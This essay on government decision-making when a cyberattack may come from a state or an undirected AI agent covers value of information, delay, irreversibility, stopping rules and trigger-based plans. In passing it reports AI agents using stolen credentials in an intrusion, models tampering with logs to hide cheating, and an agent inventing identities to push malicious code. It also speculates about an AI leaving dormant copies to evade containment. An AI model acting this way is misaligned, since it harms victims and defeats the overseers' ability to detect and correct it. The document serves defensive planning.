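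A test's value also depends on the kind of mistake it makes. Suppose a search of an AI system's records would find the order in 60 percent of state-directed attacks and would never find one in an undirected attack. If the two kinds of attack are equally likely, classifying an attack as undirected whenever no order is found would be right 80 percent of the time, the same as the 80 percent test. But the search would be worth 10.5 points, compared with 7.5 for that test, because it would never lead the government to strike an innocent country. These figures are illustrative and assume that nobody can plant a false order in the records.

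The table compares the main sources. The entries are rough judgements, since speed and cost vary a great deal between attacks.

| Source | Speed | Main cost | How easy to fake | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of machine speed | Hours | Little | Easy to hide by slowing down | Whether an AI did the work |
| Code and tools | Days | Specialists' time | Easy to copy | Links to earlier attacks |
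| Payment and hosting records | Days to weeks | Court orders, foreign help | Harder, but attackers steal accounts | Who deployed the system |
| Question to AI developers | Hours to days | A few hours' work for each developer | A bare answer is easy to fake, matching records much less so | Whose system it was, and perhaps whether anyone gave the order |
| Question to the suspected state | Hours to days | May alert a guilty state | Easy | Little without records |
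| Intercepts and informants | Fast with existing access, otherwise months | May expose the source | Hard | Who gave the order |

The fastest evidence to get is often the easiest to fake. Intercepts and informants are the best evidence that someone ordered the attack, but they are of little use in the first week unless an agency already has access. Asking AI developers directly comes closest to providing evidence that is cheap, fast and reasonably hard to fake, though how the government asks matters a lot.

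Suppose, for illustration, that developers would find and admit 30 percent of undirected AI attacks within three days, and that states would stage a false admission after 5 percent of the attacks they order. If the two kinds of attack were equally likely beforehand, an admission would lower the probability of a state-directed attack to 14 percent, and the government should cooperate. Silence would raise it only to 58 percent, so the government would continue to contain. Asking developers is worth 2.75 points, as much as the 70 percent forensic test, even though nobody would come forward in most cases.

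The answer also affects whether other tests are worth running, so asking first can save the laboratory some work. The 80 percent test would be worth 7.6 points after three days of silence but only 0.3 after an admission, assuming its errors are unrelated to the admission.

A victim that simply asks a developer whether its agents were involved is likely to get a poor answer, because the developer may not yet know what they have done, as OpenAI did not in July 2026. Asking the developer to search for specific items works better. OpenAI recounts that, besides the matching credentials, its investigation and Hugging Face's both found the same account at another company, which the agents had used to store files. An agent had posted Hugging Face credentials on an internal OpenAI server as early as 10 July, so a request to search for them might have revealed the connection several days sooner. A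 victim can share stolen credentials fairly safely once it has replaced them.

Even complete records may not be trustworthy. When OpenAI reviewed its models' behaviour after the intrusion, it found that they had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating. An AI system can therefore damage the evidence of its actions without any government telling it to. Investigators should prefer records that the system could not change.

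Players in RAND's exercise recognised that the US government would have limited access to information about an AI agent's behaviour and would depend on the owners and operators of affected networks. Much of the expertise is also in private companies. The speed of attribution therefore depends partly on whether those companies are willing to help, and improving the government's own laboratories would not remove that dependence.

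### Evidence that alerts the attacker

Collecting evidence can change the situation being investigated. An attacker that notices investigators probing its server may delete files, plant false clues or do more damage before it loses access.

Suppose the 80 percent test requires connecting to the attacker's server, and a guilty state would notice half the time and respond by doing 20 points of extra damage. At even odds, the expected extra damage is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5, so the net value of the test falls from 7.5 to 2.5. If the state could also reduce the test's accuracy to 70 percent by interfering with the evidence, the test would be worth only 2.75 before subtracting the expected extra damage, and the government would be better off not running it.

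The rule that free information never hurts a rational chooser assumes that nobody else reacts. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that Hirshleifer showed in 1971 that when someone acquires information, other people's responses can leave everyone worse off. *On Value and Strategic Role of Information in Semi-Normalized Decisions* examines a related effect, in which acquiring information publicly changes the judgements that made it seem valuable. For example, if a government announces that it is examining a particular server, whatever it finds there afterwards is weaker evidence, because the attacker has had a chance to tamper with the server. Over many attacks, better attribution can also weaken deterrence if attackers adapt to it.

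Investigators can reduce these risks by starting with evidence the victim already has, such as copies of infected disks and stored network traffic. They can then request records from outsiders such as internet providers and developers, as in the Solar Sunrise case, because the attacker is less likely to notice. Watching quietly also has a risk, since an intruder who doesn't know about the investigation can keep working. When OpenAI found a compromised server on 5 July, it took the server offline but preserved its storage, which stopped the activity there without destroying the traces.

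### Evidence that cannot change the decision

Evidence about who attacked should be judged by whether it could change the government's response, rather than by how much doubt it removes. If the probability is between 40 and 75 percent, and no available test could move it out of that range, the government should contain the damage now, even though ministers who must face the public have good reason to want a name.

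Before ordering a test, officials can write down what the government would do after each result. If the action is the same in every case, the government has no reason to delay its response for the test. Officials can use the same check to find questions that sound important but wouldn't affect their choice of action. RAND's players, for example, wanted to understand the rogue agent's motives and psychology. That could be valuable if somebody could communicate with the agent or predict its next target, but it would not help a cabinet that could only decide which data centres to isolate.

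Waiting for weak evidence is also dangerous because a government that has publicly waited for a report may feel obliged to act on it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) explains that information can't have negative value for a decision maker who can ignore it, but that even free information can do harm if she has to act on it. If a cabinet felt bound to retaliate when the 60 percent test pointed to a state, and to cooperate when it pointed to an AI, its expected loss would rise from 37.5 to 45. With the 70 percent test, the loss would stay at 37.5, so the obligation would cancel the test's entire value.

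Evidence that can't affect the immediate response may still matter for later decisions, such as whom to prosecute or where to seek compensation. Investigators should preserve it while it is fresh, and the government can contain the damage in the meantime.

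## When to wait and when to act

The 80 percent forensic test is worth 7.5 points at even odds if the result arrives at once. A real laboratory takes days, and the attacker can use that time. Waiting for a result is therefore worthwhile only if the information is worth more than the extra loss from taking the final action later.

### Three choices instead of two

A cabinet deciding whether to wait or act has three choices. It can take its final action now, contain the damage while it investigates, or investigate before doing anything. Containment can itself be the final action, if it takes the form of a lasting programme of rebuilding and hardening. As a stopgap, it means disconnecting suspect systems within hours and postponing the choice of a final response.

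A stopgap slows the attacker without stopping it. Suppose each day of delay with a stopgap in place adds 1 point of loss if a state directed the attack and 3 points if an undirected AI carried it out. At even odds, the average is 2 points a day, so the government can wait up to 7.5 ÷ 2 = 3.75 days for the test result. Without a stopgap, each day of delay might add 8 points against a state and 12 against an AI, or 10 on average. The table shows the expected losses if the result takes two days or five.

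| Choice | Result after 2 days | Result after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Contain for good now | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Contain while investigating | 34 | 40 |
| Do nothing while investigating | 50 | 80 |

The government should contain and investigate if the test takes two days, but choose its final response now if it takes five. If the stopgap worked as well as the full programme, a government that would otherwise contain for good could leave the stopgap in place and investigate for as long as it liked.

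Doing nothing while investigating makes sense only if it improves the evidence. Investigators sometimes want to watch an intruder who doesn't know he is being watched. If watching raised the test's accuracy from 80 to 90 percent, the test would be worth 15 points instead of 7.5. But leaving the systems open adds 8 points of loss a day compared with the stopgap, so waiting is worthwhile only if the result arrives within about 22 hours.

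How long a government can wait also depends on how likely it thinks it is that a state directed the attack. If the probability is 80 percent, the test is worth 7.2 points and each day of delay adds 1.4, so the government can wait about five days. If the probability is 20 percent, the test is worth 2.4 points, because it is less likely to change the response, and each day of delay adds 2.6. The government should then cooperate with the suspected state unless the result will arrive in less than a day.

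The figure of 1 point a day against a state has to cover any harm to deterrence from looking hesitant.

### When the damage accelerates

An AI agent that copies itself may not do damage at a steady rate, because each machine it takes over can help it reach others. The next table keeps the delay cost against a state at 1 point a day and compares three assumptions about an undirected AI, where t is the number of days. It shows the expected delay cost at even odds and the longest wait that the 80 percent test can justify. Nobody has good figures for how fast such an agent would spread, so the curves are only illustrations.

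| Total delay cost if undirected AI | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 3 days | Break-even wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3t | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3.75 days |
| 2^t − 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | About 3.6 days |
| 4^t − 1 | 2 | 8.5 | 33 | About 1.9 days |

After one day, a cabinet could not tell the first case from the third, because an undirected AI would have added 3 points of loss in both. By the third day, it would have added 9 points in one case and 63 in the other. Losses cannot keep growing that fast for long, since the agent eventually runs out of machines to infect, but by then there may be little left for the final response to save.

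A government that doesn't know how fast an attack is growing should plan for a rate close to the faster of the plausible ones. If growth is equally likely to follow 2^t − 1 or 4^t − 1, the break-even wait is about 2.3 days, which is closer to the 1.9 days for the faster rate than to the 3.6 days for the slower one. Measuring how fast the attack is spreading may therefore be more urgent than finding out who is behind it.

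Before a government retaliates, it most needs to check whether the attacker is an undirected AI, because striking an innocent country has the largest loss in the original table. This possibility may also allow the least time for checking, since an AI would keep spreading during the investigation. A better stopgap can ease this problem even if forensics don't improve. For example, a stopgap that slowed the growth from 4^t − 1 to 2^t − 1 would nearly double the break-even wait.

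### Actions that cannot be undone

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied irreversible decisions such as whether to develop a wilderness. A planner who leaves the land alone can develop it later, but she cannot restore it once it is developed. If she expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, leaving it alone has an extra value that a comparison of today's expected benefits misses. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists call this extra value quasi-option value, or option value for short, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Arrow and Fisher derived it for a planner who is indifferent to risk, so it doesn't depend on the planner being cautious.

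In the original table, at an 80 percent probability of a state-directed attack, retaliation has an expected loss of 36 and containment 39, so a cabinet that considered only these figures would retaliate. But if the 80 percent test will give a result tomorrow, containing until then has an expected loss of 30.2 (28.8 plus 1.4 for the delay), which makes waiting a day better than retaliating now.

Adding option value to the 7.2 points the test is worth would be a mistake. The stopgap is valuable here because it lets the government use the test result, and the 7.2 points already include that benefit. *Information and the concept of option value* finds that option value is distinct from the value of information but limited by it.

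Arrow and Fisher's result also depends on how the information arrives. *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that they assumed "independent learning", in which the planner learns about the future whether or not she develops the land. After a cyberattack, a government may learn more by acting. If it isolates a data centre and the attacks stop, it has good evidence of where they came from. If it cooperates with the suspected state, it may see records that no laboratory could obtain. In such cases, the value of information can favour acting early.

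### "Do the reversible thing first"

Officials might summarize this as "do the reversible thing first", which works well when the situation stays the same while they wait. A government suspected of the attack will still be there next week, just as a wilderness will next year.

The slogan can fail when waiting has permanent effects. A regulator can relax pollution controls that prove unnecessary, but may not be able to repair an ecosystem that collapses while it waits. In this case, the same reasoning that favoured holding back for Arrow and Fisher's planner favours acting early. The OECD similarly notes that both the benefits a policy protects and the money spent on it may be impossible to recover.

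An undirected AI attack can put a government in the polluter's position. Disconnecting its own systems is reversible, but the AI's spread through other countries' networks may not be. Suppose the damage follows the fastest curve and the laboratory needs three days. With only a stopgap in place, the expected loss from waiting is 33 points, far more than the test's value of 7.5. The government could also give the suspected state a list of infected machines and the means to block the agent, though it could never take that information back. Suppose sharing it adds 6 points of loss if the state is guilty, on top of the 3 points for three days' delay, but limits the loss from waiting to 5 points if the attacker is an AI. The expected loss from waiting then falls to 7 points, just below the test's value, so the government can take this small irreversible step and investigate before taking a larger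 one.

A cabinet should ask which options it would lose by waiting until tomorrow, as well as which later options an action would rule out. For example, an internet provider might delete its logs, or an AI attacker might reach networks that nobody can isolate.

### A rule for when to stop investigating

Evidence usually arrives in pieces, so a government has to decide again after each piece whether to act or wait for another. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, who also proposed the worst-loss rule, developed a statistical test for this kind of problem. The investigator multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the results so far. She stops when the product rises to an upper limit or falls to a lower one, and otherwise collects another result. If a is the acceptable chance of blaming a state for an undirected AI attack, and b the acceptable chance of blaming an AI for a state-directed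 one, the limits are approximately:

upper limit = (1 − b) ÷ a

lower limit = b ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose a government accepts a 2 percent chance of the first mistake and a 10 percent chance of the second. This sets the limits at 45 and about 0.1. Each result from an 80 percent test multiplies the likelihood ratio by 4 if it points to a state and by one quarter if it points to an AI. The investigators therefore stop when results pointing to a state are three ahead (a ratio of 64) or results pointing to an AI are two ahead (1/16). Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other procedure with the same error rates needs fewer results on average.

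A government can also derive the limits from its losses. Suppose it gets a result every day from a new, independent test that is 80 percent accurate, and each day of delay adds 1 point of loss if the attacker is a state and 3 if it is an AI. Starting from even odds, the rule with the lowest expected loss is the same one. The government retaliates when results pointing to a state are three ahead, which puts the probability of a state attack at 98 percent, and cooperates when results pointing to an AI are two ahead, which puts it at 6 percent. Its expected loss is 24.6, compared with 32 if it acted after a single day's test and 37.5 if it chose permanent containment at the start. The investigation takes about four days on average. The government would strike an innocent country in about 1.5 percent of undirected AI attacks and cooperate with a guilty one in about 6 percent of state-directed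 attacks.

These stopping points are much further apart than the threshold probabilities of 38 and 76 percent, which apply if the government has to choose now. At 80 percent, retaliation is the best final action, but testing for another day first is better, so a cabinet that struck as soon as the probability passed 76 percent would stop testing too early.

The rule changes if an undirected AI does damage on the fastest curve. Delay then adds 3 points of loss on the first day, 12 on the second and 48 on the third. The government should still wait one day for the first test. If the result points to an AI, it should cooperate at once, because another day would add more loss than a second test could save. If the result points to a state, it should wait for a second test. It should retaliate if both tests point to a state, and contain the attacker permanently if they disagree. The expected loss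 of this plan is 30. The plan requires more evidence for retaliation than for cooperation because mistaken retaliation does more harm and because delay adds less loss when the attacker is probably a state.

It is optimistic to assume that the daily tests are independent. If later reports share a source with earlier ones, they add little information, and the government has less reason to keep waiting.

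### What hurricane evacuations show

Officials who order hurricane evacuations face a similar choice with much better data. Forecasts improve as a storm approaches, but people need time to leave. Planners calculate each community's clearance time, the time from the decision to evacuate until the last car is safe (Hawaiʻi Public Radio interview, 2023). Some small towns need less than 12 hours, while the Florida Keys could need two days. If officials give the order with less time than that remaining, some people will still be on the road when the storm arrives.

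Kim and Bickel (2007), in *Roads or Radar*, model an official who can order an evacuation, ignore the storm or wait for another forecast. She evacuates if the probability of a strike is above an upper threshold, ignores the storm if it is below a lower one, and waits in between. In their 30-stage example, evacuation costs 1 and a strike on an unevacuated area costs 5. One stage before the storm arrives, the official should not evacuate even if the probability of a strike is 87 percent, because almost nobody would get out in time. Cooperation against a fast-spreading AI could also start too late to help.

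Under the simplest rule, officials prepare if C, the cost of preparing, is less than p × L, the probability of a strike multiplied by the loss if it hits an unprotected target. Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, instead treat the decision as a choice between preparing and waiting, which comes up again every six hours. Their rule is to prepare only if C is less than p × L minus the value of waiting. Suppose preparing costs 20, an unprotected strike costs 100 and the probability is 30 percent. Officials following the simple rule would prepare, because 20 is less than 30. If waiting for the next forecast is worth 12, officials following the new rule would wait, because 20 is more than 18.

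In *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, Regnier and Harr (2006) tested this approach on the tracks of past storms. In examples for Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, planning for future forecasts saved up to 8 percent compared with applying the simple rule afresh to each forecast. The saving was modest, but it came from using existing forecasts better. According to Kim and Bickel (2008), the cost of preparing in the model could rise either steadily or exponentially as time ran out.

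Being cautious about hurricanes leads to many false alarms. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, calculated that officials who accept at most a 10 percent chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must expect at least 76 percent of their evacuations to be unnecessary. In some places the figure is over 90 percent. An unnecessary evacuation can still be the right decision, because officials have to order it before they know where the storm will go. Similarly, a government determined to catch nearly every runaway AI early will isolate many data centres unnecessarily. It might reasonably accept false alarms that lead to isolation, which it can reverse, but not ones that lead to retaliation.

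Responding faster also lets officials wait for better information before they decide. In the US National Hurricane Center's figures for 2007, which Kim and Bickel reproduce, the circle with a two-thirds chance of containing the storm's centre had a radius of 179 nautical miles three days ahead and 69 one day ahead. Regnier estimated that deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier 2020) found that for some regions that now decide two to three days ahead, each six hours saved could cut the false alarm rate by more than 10 percent. Kim and Bickel point out that if people could evacuate instantly, officials would do as well as if they had perfect forecasts. Likewise, a government that can isolate its networks in an hour has less need to know in advance whether an attack will spread.

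Waiting is riskier during a cyberattack than before a hurricane, because an attacker may notice the investigation and plant false clues. Hurricanes also usually give several days' warning, and decades of storm tracks show how much better a forecast will be tomorrow. In *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation*, Regnier and Harr propose giving officials an "information forecast", which estimates how the uncertainty will shrink. Analysts of a cyberattack have no comparable record, but they could still give a rough version. If they report a 60 percent probability that a state is responsible, they could add which results they expect tomorrow and how much those might change that probability. A cabinet needs such an estimate to judge whether waiting is worthwhile.

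### "Hurry up and wait"

Officials under pressure may not weigh delay in this way. In the Center for Strategic and International Studies wargames, Harding and colleagues gave senior experts three scenarios and asked each group at the end whether the United States was at war.

| Suspected attacker | Target | Deaths | Attribution | "At war" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electricity grid in winter | A few, indirect | Security firms disagree; no official assessment | 6 of 10 |
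| China | Chicago water plant | Tens | Low confidence | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence | 8 of 9 |

The group facing Russia had the weakest evidence and split over what to do with it. Some players wanted to name Russia at once because they feared that a long wait would fail to deter it. Others wanted definite attribution first, partly because they doubted that allies would support force without it. Some also wanted room to back down if the attacker proved to be a criminal group. One player said they needed to "hurry up and wait". A stopgap allows something close to this, because the government acts quickly on its own systems and slowly against anyone else.

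Players with cyber expertise told the Russia group that a cyber counterattack would take weeks to prepare. The delay frustrated the other players, but it means a government loses less by waiting for evidence. If a counterattack can't be ready for two weeks, a four-day investigation doesn't delay it, provided that preparations go ahead in the meantime. The investigation would delay only responses that are ready now.

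Players were slower to respond when they were less sure who the attacker was, but it is unclear how much of this was due to attribution, because the death toll and the adversary's strength varied along with confidence. The Russia group may have held back because of the weak evidence, the small number of deaths or Russia's nuclear weapons. Low confidence did not always lead to a mild response. The China group also had only a low-confidence attribution, yet most of its members thought the country was at war, probably because China was blockading Taiwan in the same scenario. On worksheets completed before any discussion, the cyber responses players preferred had an average strength of 6 for Iran, 5.5 for China and 4 for Russia.

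Harding and colleagues acknowledge this problem and propose 30 to 40 further games to separate the variables. To study attacks that could come from either a state or an AI, they would also need a scenario in which no government was responsible. Most players said the attacker's intent did not matter, and one cared more about changing the attacker's view of the risks. That aim is reasonable against Iran, but an AI acting without orders may have no view of the risks to change.

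### Public support for retaliation

In a survey experiment, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023, *Responding to Uncertainty*) described attacks to members of the public and varied the method, the damage, and the certainty and timing of attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack. Uncertain attribution and late discovery reduced that support, for both physical attacks and cyberattacks. A government that waits for better evidence may therefore gain support for retaliation as attribution becomes more certain but lose some as time passes.

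Jardine and Porter conclude from an experiment in *Pick Your Poison* that uncertain attribution weakens deterrence but helps to limit escalation, because it makes people less likely to support harsher retaliation.

Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, studied the related problem of deniability, where an attacker has given itself a way to deny involvement even if everyone knows it is guilty. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. The scenario described either an armed attack or a cyberattack by the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no named sponsor. About 41 percent of cadets chose to escalate after a cyberattack, and only 5 percent did after an armed attack. But overall, they responded more mildly to deniable attacks. When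 the Iranian army was responsible, 27 percent wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7 percent when the attackers were insurgents with known ties to Iran.

The difference in escalation is partly a result of how Sukin and Hedgecock measured it. They counted an armed reply to a cyberattack as escalation, but an armed reply to an armed attack could count only if it hit the sponsor instead of the insurgents. All cadets chose from the same list, so those who read about a cyberattack had more ways to escalate. To account for this, the researchers compared the cadets' choices with random ones. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 percent of the cadets' choices were escalation, compared with 43 percent of random choices. After an armed attack by the same group, 9 percent of the cadets' choices were escalation, compared with 29 percent of random choices. The effect is therefore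 real, but smaller than the difference between 54 and 9 percent.

*Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) provides the most direct evidence on how much certainty people require before supporting retaliation. The researchers asked 2,025 Americans to choose between pairs of scenarios that differed in the suspected country, the certainty of the intelligence, the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. For example, intelligence agencies might be 70 percent certain that China was responsible in one scenario, and 40 percent certain that the United Kingdom was responsible in the other. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) reports that the public's threshold for supporting retaliation was about 60 percent certainty. At the same level of certainty, people were more willing to retaliate against China than against the United Kingdom.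 Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

In the original illustrative table, a government should retaliate only above 76 percent. This threshold is not strictly comparable with the survey's, because the survey included economic and diplomatic retaliation as well as military force, and its respondents chose between countries, with no AI among the suspects. Even so, the public could support retaliation before the evidence justifies it. Public pressure would probably be strongest when the suspect is a known rival, which is also the kind of country an imitator would choose to frame.

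## Working out responses before a crisis

Before an attack, when nobody is demanding a culprit, officials can estimate losses, find threshold probabilities and decide how long to wait for evidence. They can use Robust Decision Making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND. Analysts start with the available plans and look for the circumstances in which each would fail, without first having to agree on how likely those circumstances are.

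### How Robust Decision Making works

The method has four steps:

1. List the actions the government could take, the uncertainties it doesn't control, the measures by which it will judge the results, and the relationships that connect all these, usually in a computer model.
2. Run each plan through many cases. Each case combines one value for every uncertainty.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which a plan fails. Often a few uncertainties account for most of the failures.
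4. Revise the plan to cope with those conditions, then run it through the cases again.

For a cyberattack, the actions are the rows of the loss table. The uncertainties include who attacked, how well isolation works and how fast the attack spreads. The relationships are the formulas for loss, and the measure could be expected loss or regret.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) contrasts this with planning that starts from a forecast. If people can't agree on the forecast, they reach no decision, and if they do agree, they may be overconfident in a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Both problems also arise in attribution, where a cabinet may argue for days over the culprit or settle on the obvious suspect.

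One reason to do this work before a crisis is that it is slow. Lempert describes the wider family of methods as combining analysis with deliberation, with experts and decision makers developing solutions together. Ministers, network operators and diplomats can't do that in an afternoon while power stations are failing. The analysis also needs facts that are hard to collect during an attack. In the European exercises, Shamir and colleagues found that national agencies couldn't decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was. The last step may also require new equipment or agreements, which take months.

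The results depend on the cases that analysts choose. A plan that fails in 30 of 100 cases does not necessarily have a 30 percent chance of failing, because the cases may not be equally likely. The method also cannot reveal a weakness that depends on a factor the analysts did not vary.

### Stress-testing containment

In the original illustrative table, containment has a loss of 40 against a state and 35 against an AI, so its expected loss at even odds is 37.5. Cooperation's expected loss is 45, so containment is the best action only while its two losses add up to less than 90. If a leak in the isolation raised containment's loss against an AI from 35 to 50, the two actions would have equal expected losses. Containment would still be the choice under minimax regret, because its worst regret would be 40, compared with 60 for cooperation.

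A fuller test also varies the probability that a state directed the attack. The next table shows the expected loss from containment in twelve cases, with the loss fixed at 40 if the attacker is a state. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Probability of a state-directed attack | Best alternative to containment | Isolation works (AI loss 35) | Isolation leaks (AI loss 50) | Isolation leaks badly (AI loss 65) |
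|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | Cooperate, 38 | 37 | 46 | 55 |
| 50 percent | Cooperate, 45 | 37.5 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 60 percent | Cooperate or retaliate, 52 | 38 | 44 | 50 |
| 70 percent | Retaliate, 44 | 38.5 | 43 | 47.5 |

Containment is the best action in seven of the twelve cases, tied in one and worse in four. It is best in every case where isolation works, so the other five all involve a leak. At 60 percent, it is no worse than either alternative even with a bad leak, because both alternatives do worst there. If its loss against a state were 50 instead of 40, it would be best in only three cases.

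The plan is therefore most vulnerable to isolation failing. One revision is to contain at once, check after a day whether the attack is still getting through, and switch to the best alternative if containment has become the worse choice. If each day of delay loses 1 point against a state and 3 against an AI, as assumed earlier for a stopgap, the revised plan is never more than 2.2 points worse than the best alternative in these cases, while the original plan could be 17 points worse.

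A drill before any attack would be better still, because it leaves time to repair leaks in the isolation. Such repairs are probably impossible once the attack has started. Suppose isolation is equally likely to work or to leak badly, and the attacker is equally likely to be a state or an autonomous AI. Checking after a day then gives an expected loss of 42.25, while finding and repairing any leak beforehand gives 37.5.

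### A plan with triggers

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that sets off an action or forces a decision. The plan below uses the illustrative thresholds of 38 and 76 percent. It allows three days for the investigation because, at even odds, the 80 percent forensic test justified waiting up to 3.75 days.

| When | Condition | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hours | A serious attack is under way, whoever is behind it | Replace credentials, isolate suspect systems, save logs, ask AI developers to search their records | Operators and the national cyber agency, under standing orders |
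| Every day | The attack is spreading beyond the isolated systems | Bring the review forward; consider sharing a list of infected machines abroad | A named minister |
| At any review | Probability of a state-directed attack below 38 percent, and no pending test worth the wait | Cooperate with the suspected state | Cabinet |
| At any review | Probability above 76 percent, based partly on evidence that is hard to forge, and no pending test worth the wait | Retaliate | Head of government, with the cabinet |
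| Third day | Probability between the two thresholds, and no pending test worth the wait | Make containment permanent | Cabinet |
| Before reconnecting | Investigators have removed the attacker | Restore systems in stages | National cyber agency |

The probability thresholds should change if isolation leaks. With a loss of 50 against an AI, containment is the best final action only between 50 and 71 percent, so the cabinet needs the engineers' report as well as the intelligence estimate. If the plan fixed the thresholds without allowing for a leak, the government would stay in containment too long.

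Plans often omit the last row. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original problem. An AI might leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when the restrictions end. That example is speculative, but any intruder can leave a way back in.

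### Fixed triggers or discretion

The main advantage of a fixed trigger is speed, and officials in the European exercises made agreed thresholds one of their priorities. A trigger can also restrain a frightened cabinet, because a minister can cite a standard of proof written before the crisis when further attacks create pressure for aggressive action.

Triggers also help people outside the cabinet. Mengesha cites experiments, based on climate policy, in which a group must invest enough to avoid a catastrophe. When the players don't know where the danger point lies, cooperation collapses, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects too little from the others. A power company deciding whether to disconnect itself is in a similar position if it doesn't know what its neighbours or the government will do.

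Mengesha proposes a registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies file "if-then" plans before a crisis. Each plan would state a threshold, an action and the resources set aside for it. A public authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, and a company that failed to act when its own threshold was met could forfeit a bond. This scheme suits measures such as isolating a data centre but is a poor fit for retaliation, because a government should not lose money for deciding against starting a war.

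The obvious objection to fixed triggers is that they may not fit an unexpected crisis. For example, a plan written for a hostile state and a runaway AI may have to deal with two teenage attackers. Thresholds can also be set too low or too high. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed. Organisations therefore tend to prefer vague commitments, which also let managers avoid saying what they would sacrifice.

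Attackers may learn the triggers too. A state that knows the government will isolate a region after five compromised power stations can stop at four. A saboteur could, with little effort, compromise a fifth so that the government shuts down its own network. Governments can reduce both problems by keeping technical thresholds secret and publishing only the standard of proof for retaliation, which can't deter attackers who don't know about it. Mengesha's registry would similarly make scenarios widely available but restrict access to filings.

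How automatic a trigger is should depend on how easily the government can reverse the action. Replacing credentials can be fully automatic. A trigger for retaliation should only require the cabinet to meet and decide by a stated time. Ministers who depart from the plan could be required to record why, so that the plan remains the default but does not bind them when the facts are new.

### What automated defences may do unasked

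An AI agent can move through a network faster than officials can respond, so some defences have to act without waiting for approval. Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers for accidents, which end when someone disconnects the systems involved. A circuit breaker acts automatically and resets quickly, like the American rule that halts stock trading after a steep fall or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when readings leave the safe range. Against an AI that is actively resisting control, he recommends escalation, meaning deliberate steps of increasing severity with approval from progressively higher levels of government.

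If staff can restore services quickly after a false alarm, automatic isolation can be worthwhile even when most alarms are false. Suppose an alarm warns that an AI is spreading in a data centre. Isolating the data centre at once would prevent 20 points of damage if the alarm is real, but interrupting services would lose 8 points whether it is real or not. A person could check the alarm first, but this would take an hour, during which a real AI would do 6 of the 20 points of damage. On these illustrative numbers, automatic isolation is better only if more than 57 percent of alarms are real. If staff could restore services within the hour after a false alarm, reducing that loss to 1 point, automatic isolation would be better if more than about 14 percent were real.

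Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if somebody tampers with them. That is sensible for a data centre running AI agents, but in power and water systems it could help a state attacker, who could black out a city by attacking the breakers instead of the generators. Where people depend on the service, switching to manual control may be safer than disconnecting. He accepts that automatic triggers generally don't suit the most drastic shutdowns, because a false alarm would do too much harm, but he doesn't rule them out if an AI has already stopped people from responding.

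It is reasonable to let automated defences isolate their owner's machines, cancel credentials and save records, but not to let them enter a foreign network or change the readiness of military forces. Mistakes in the permitted actions mostly harm the owner and can usually be reversed, whereas entering a foreign network or changing military readiness by mistake could look like retaliation before any minister knew there had been an attack.

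According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the leaders of the United States and China agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent did not define "major", so it is unclear whether the agreement would cover an automated program that disabled a server in the other country.

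### What existing frameworks leave out

Most published plans deal with loss of human control over an AI system. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend common criteria for detection, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, and rapid, flexible containment. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, the same weakness the stress test found.

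The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has proposed a scale that could supply thresholds. IST's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The scale tracks seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and sorts the evidence into levels.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
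| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Indicators seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Several real incidents with a consistent pattern across different uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

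The scale is hard to use as a trigger. In August 2026, IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed that summer's incidents at Level 2, including the Hugging Face intrusion and a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent invented online identities to press a software project into accepting malicious code. IST identified unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation as indicators in the UK test. That test belongs at Level 4 if meeting any one of the level's conditions is enough, but not if all of them are required. A government that had tied emergency powers to Level 4 would have had to decide during the incident which reading applied.

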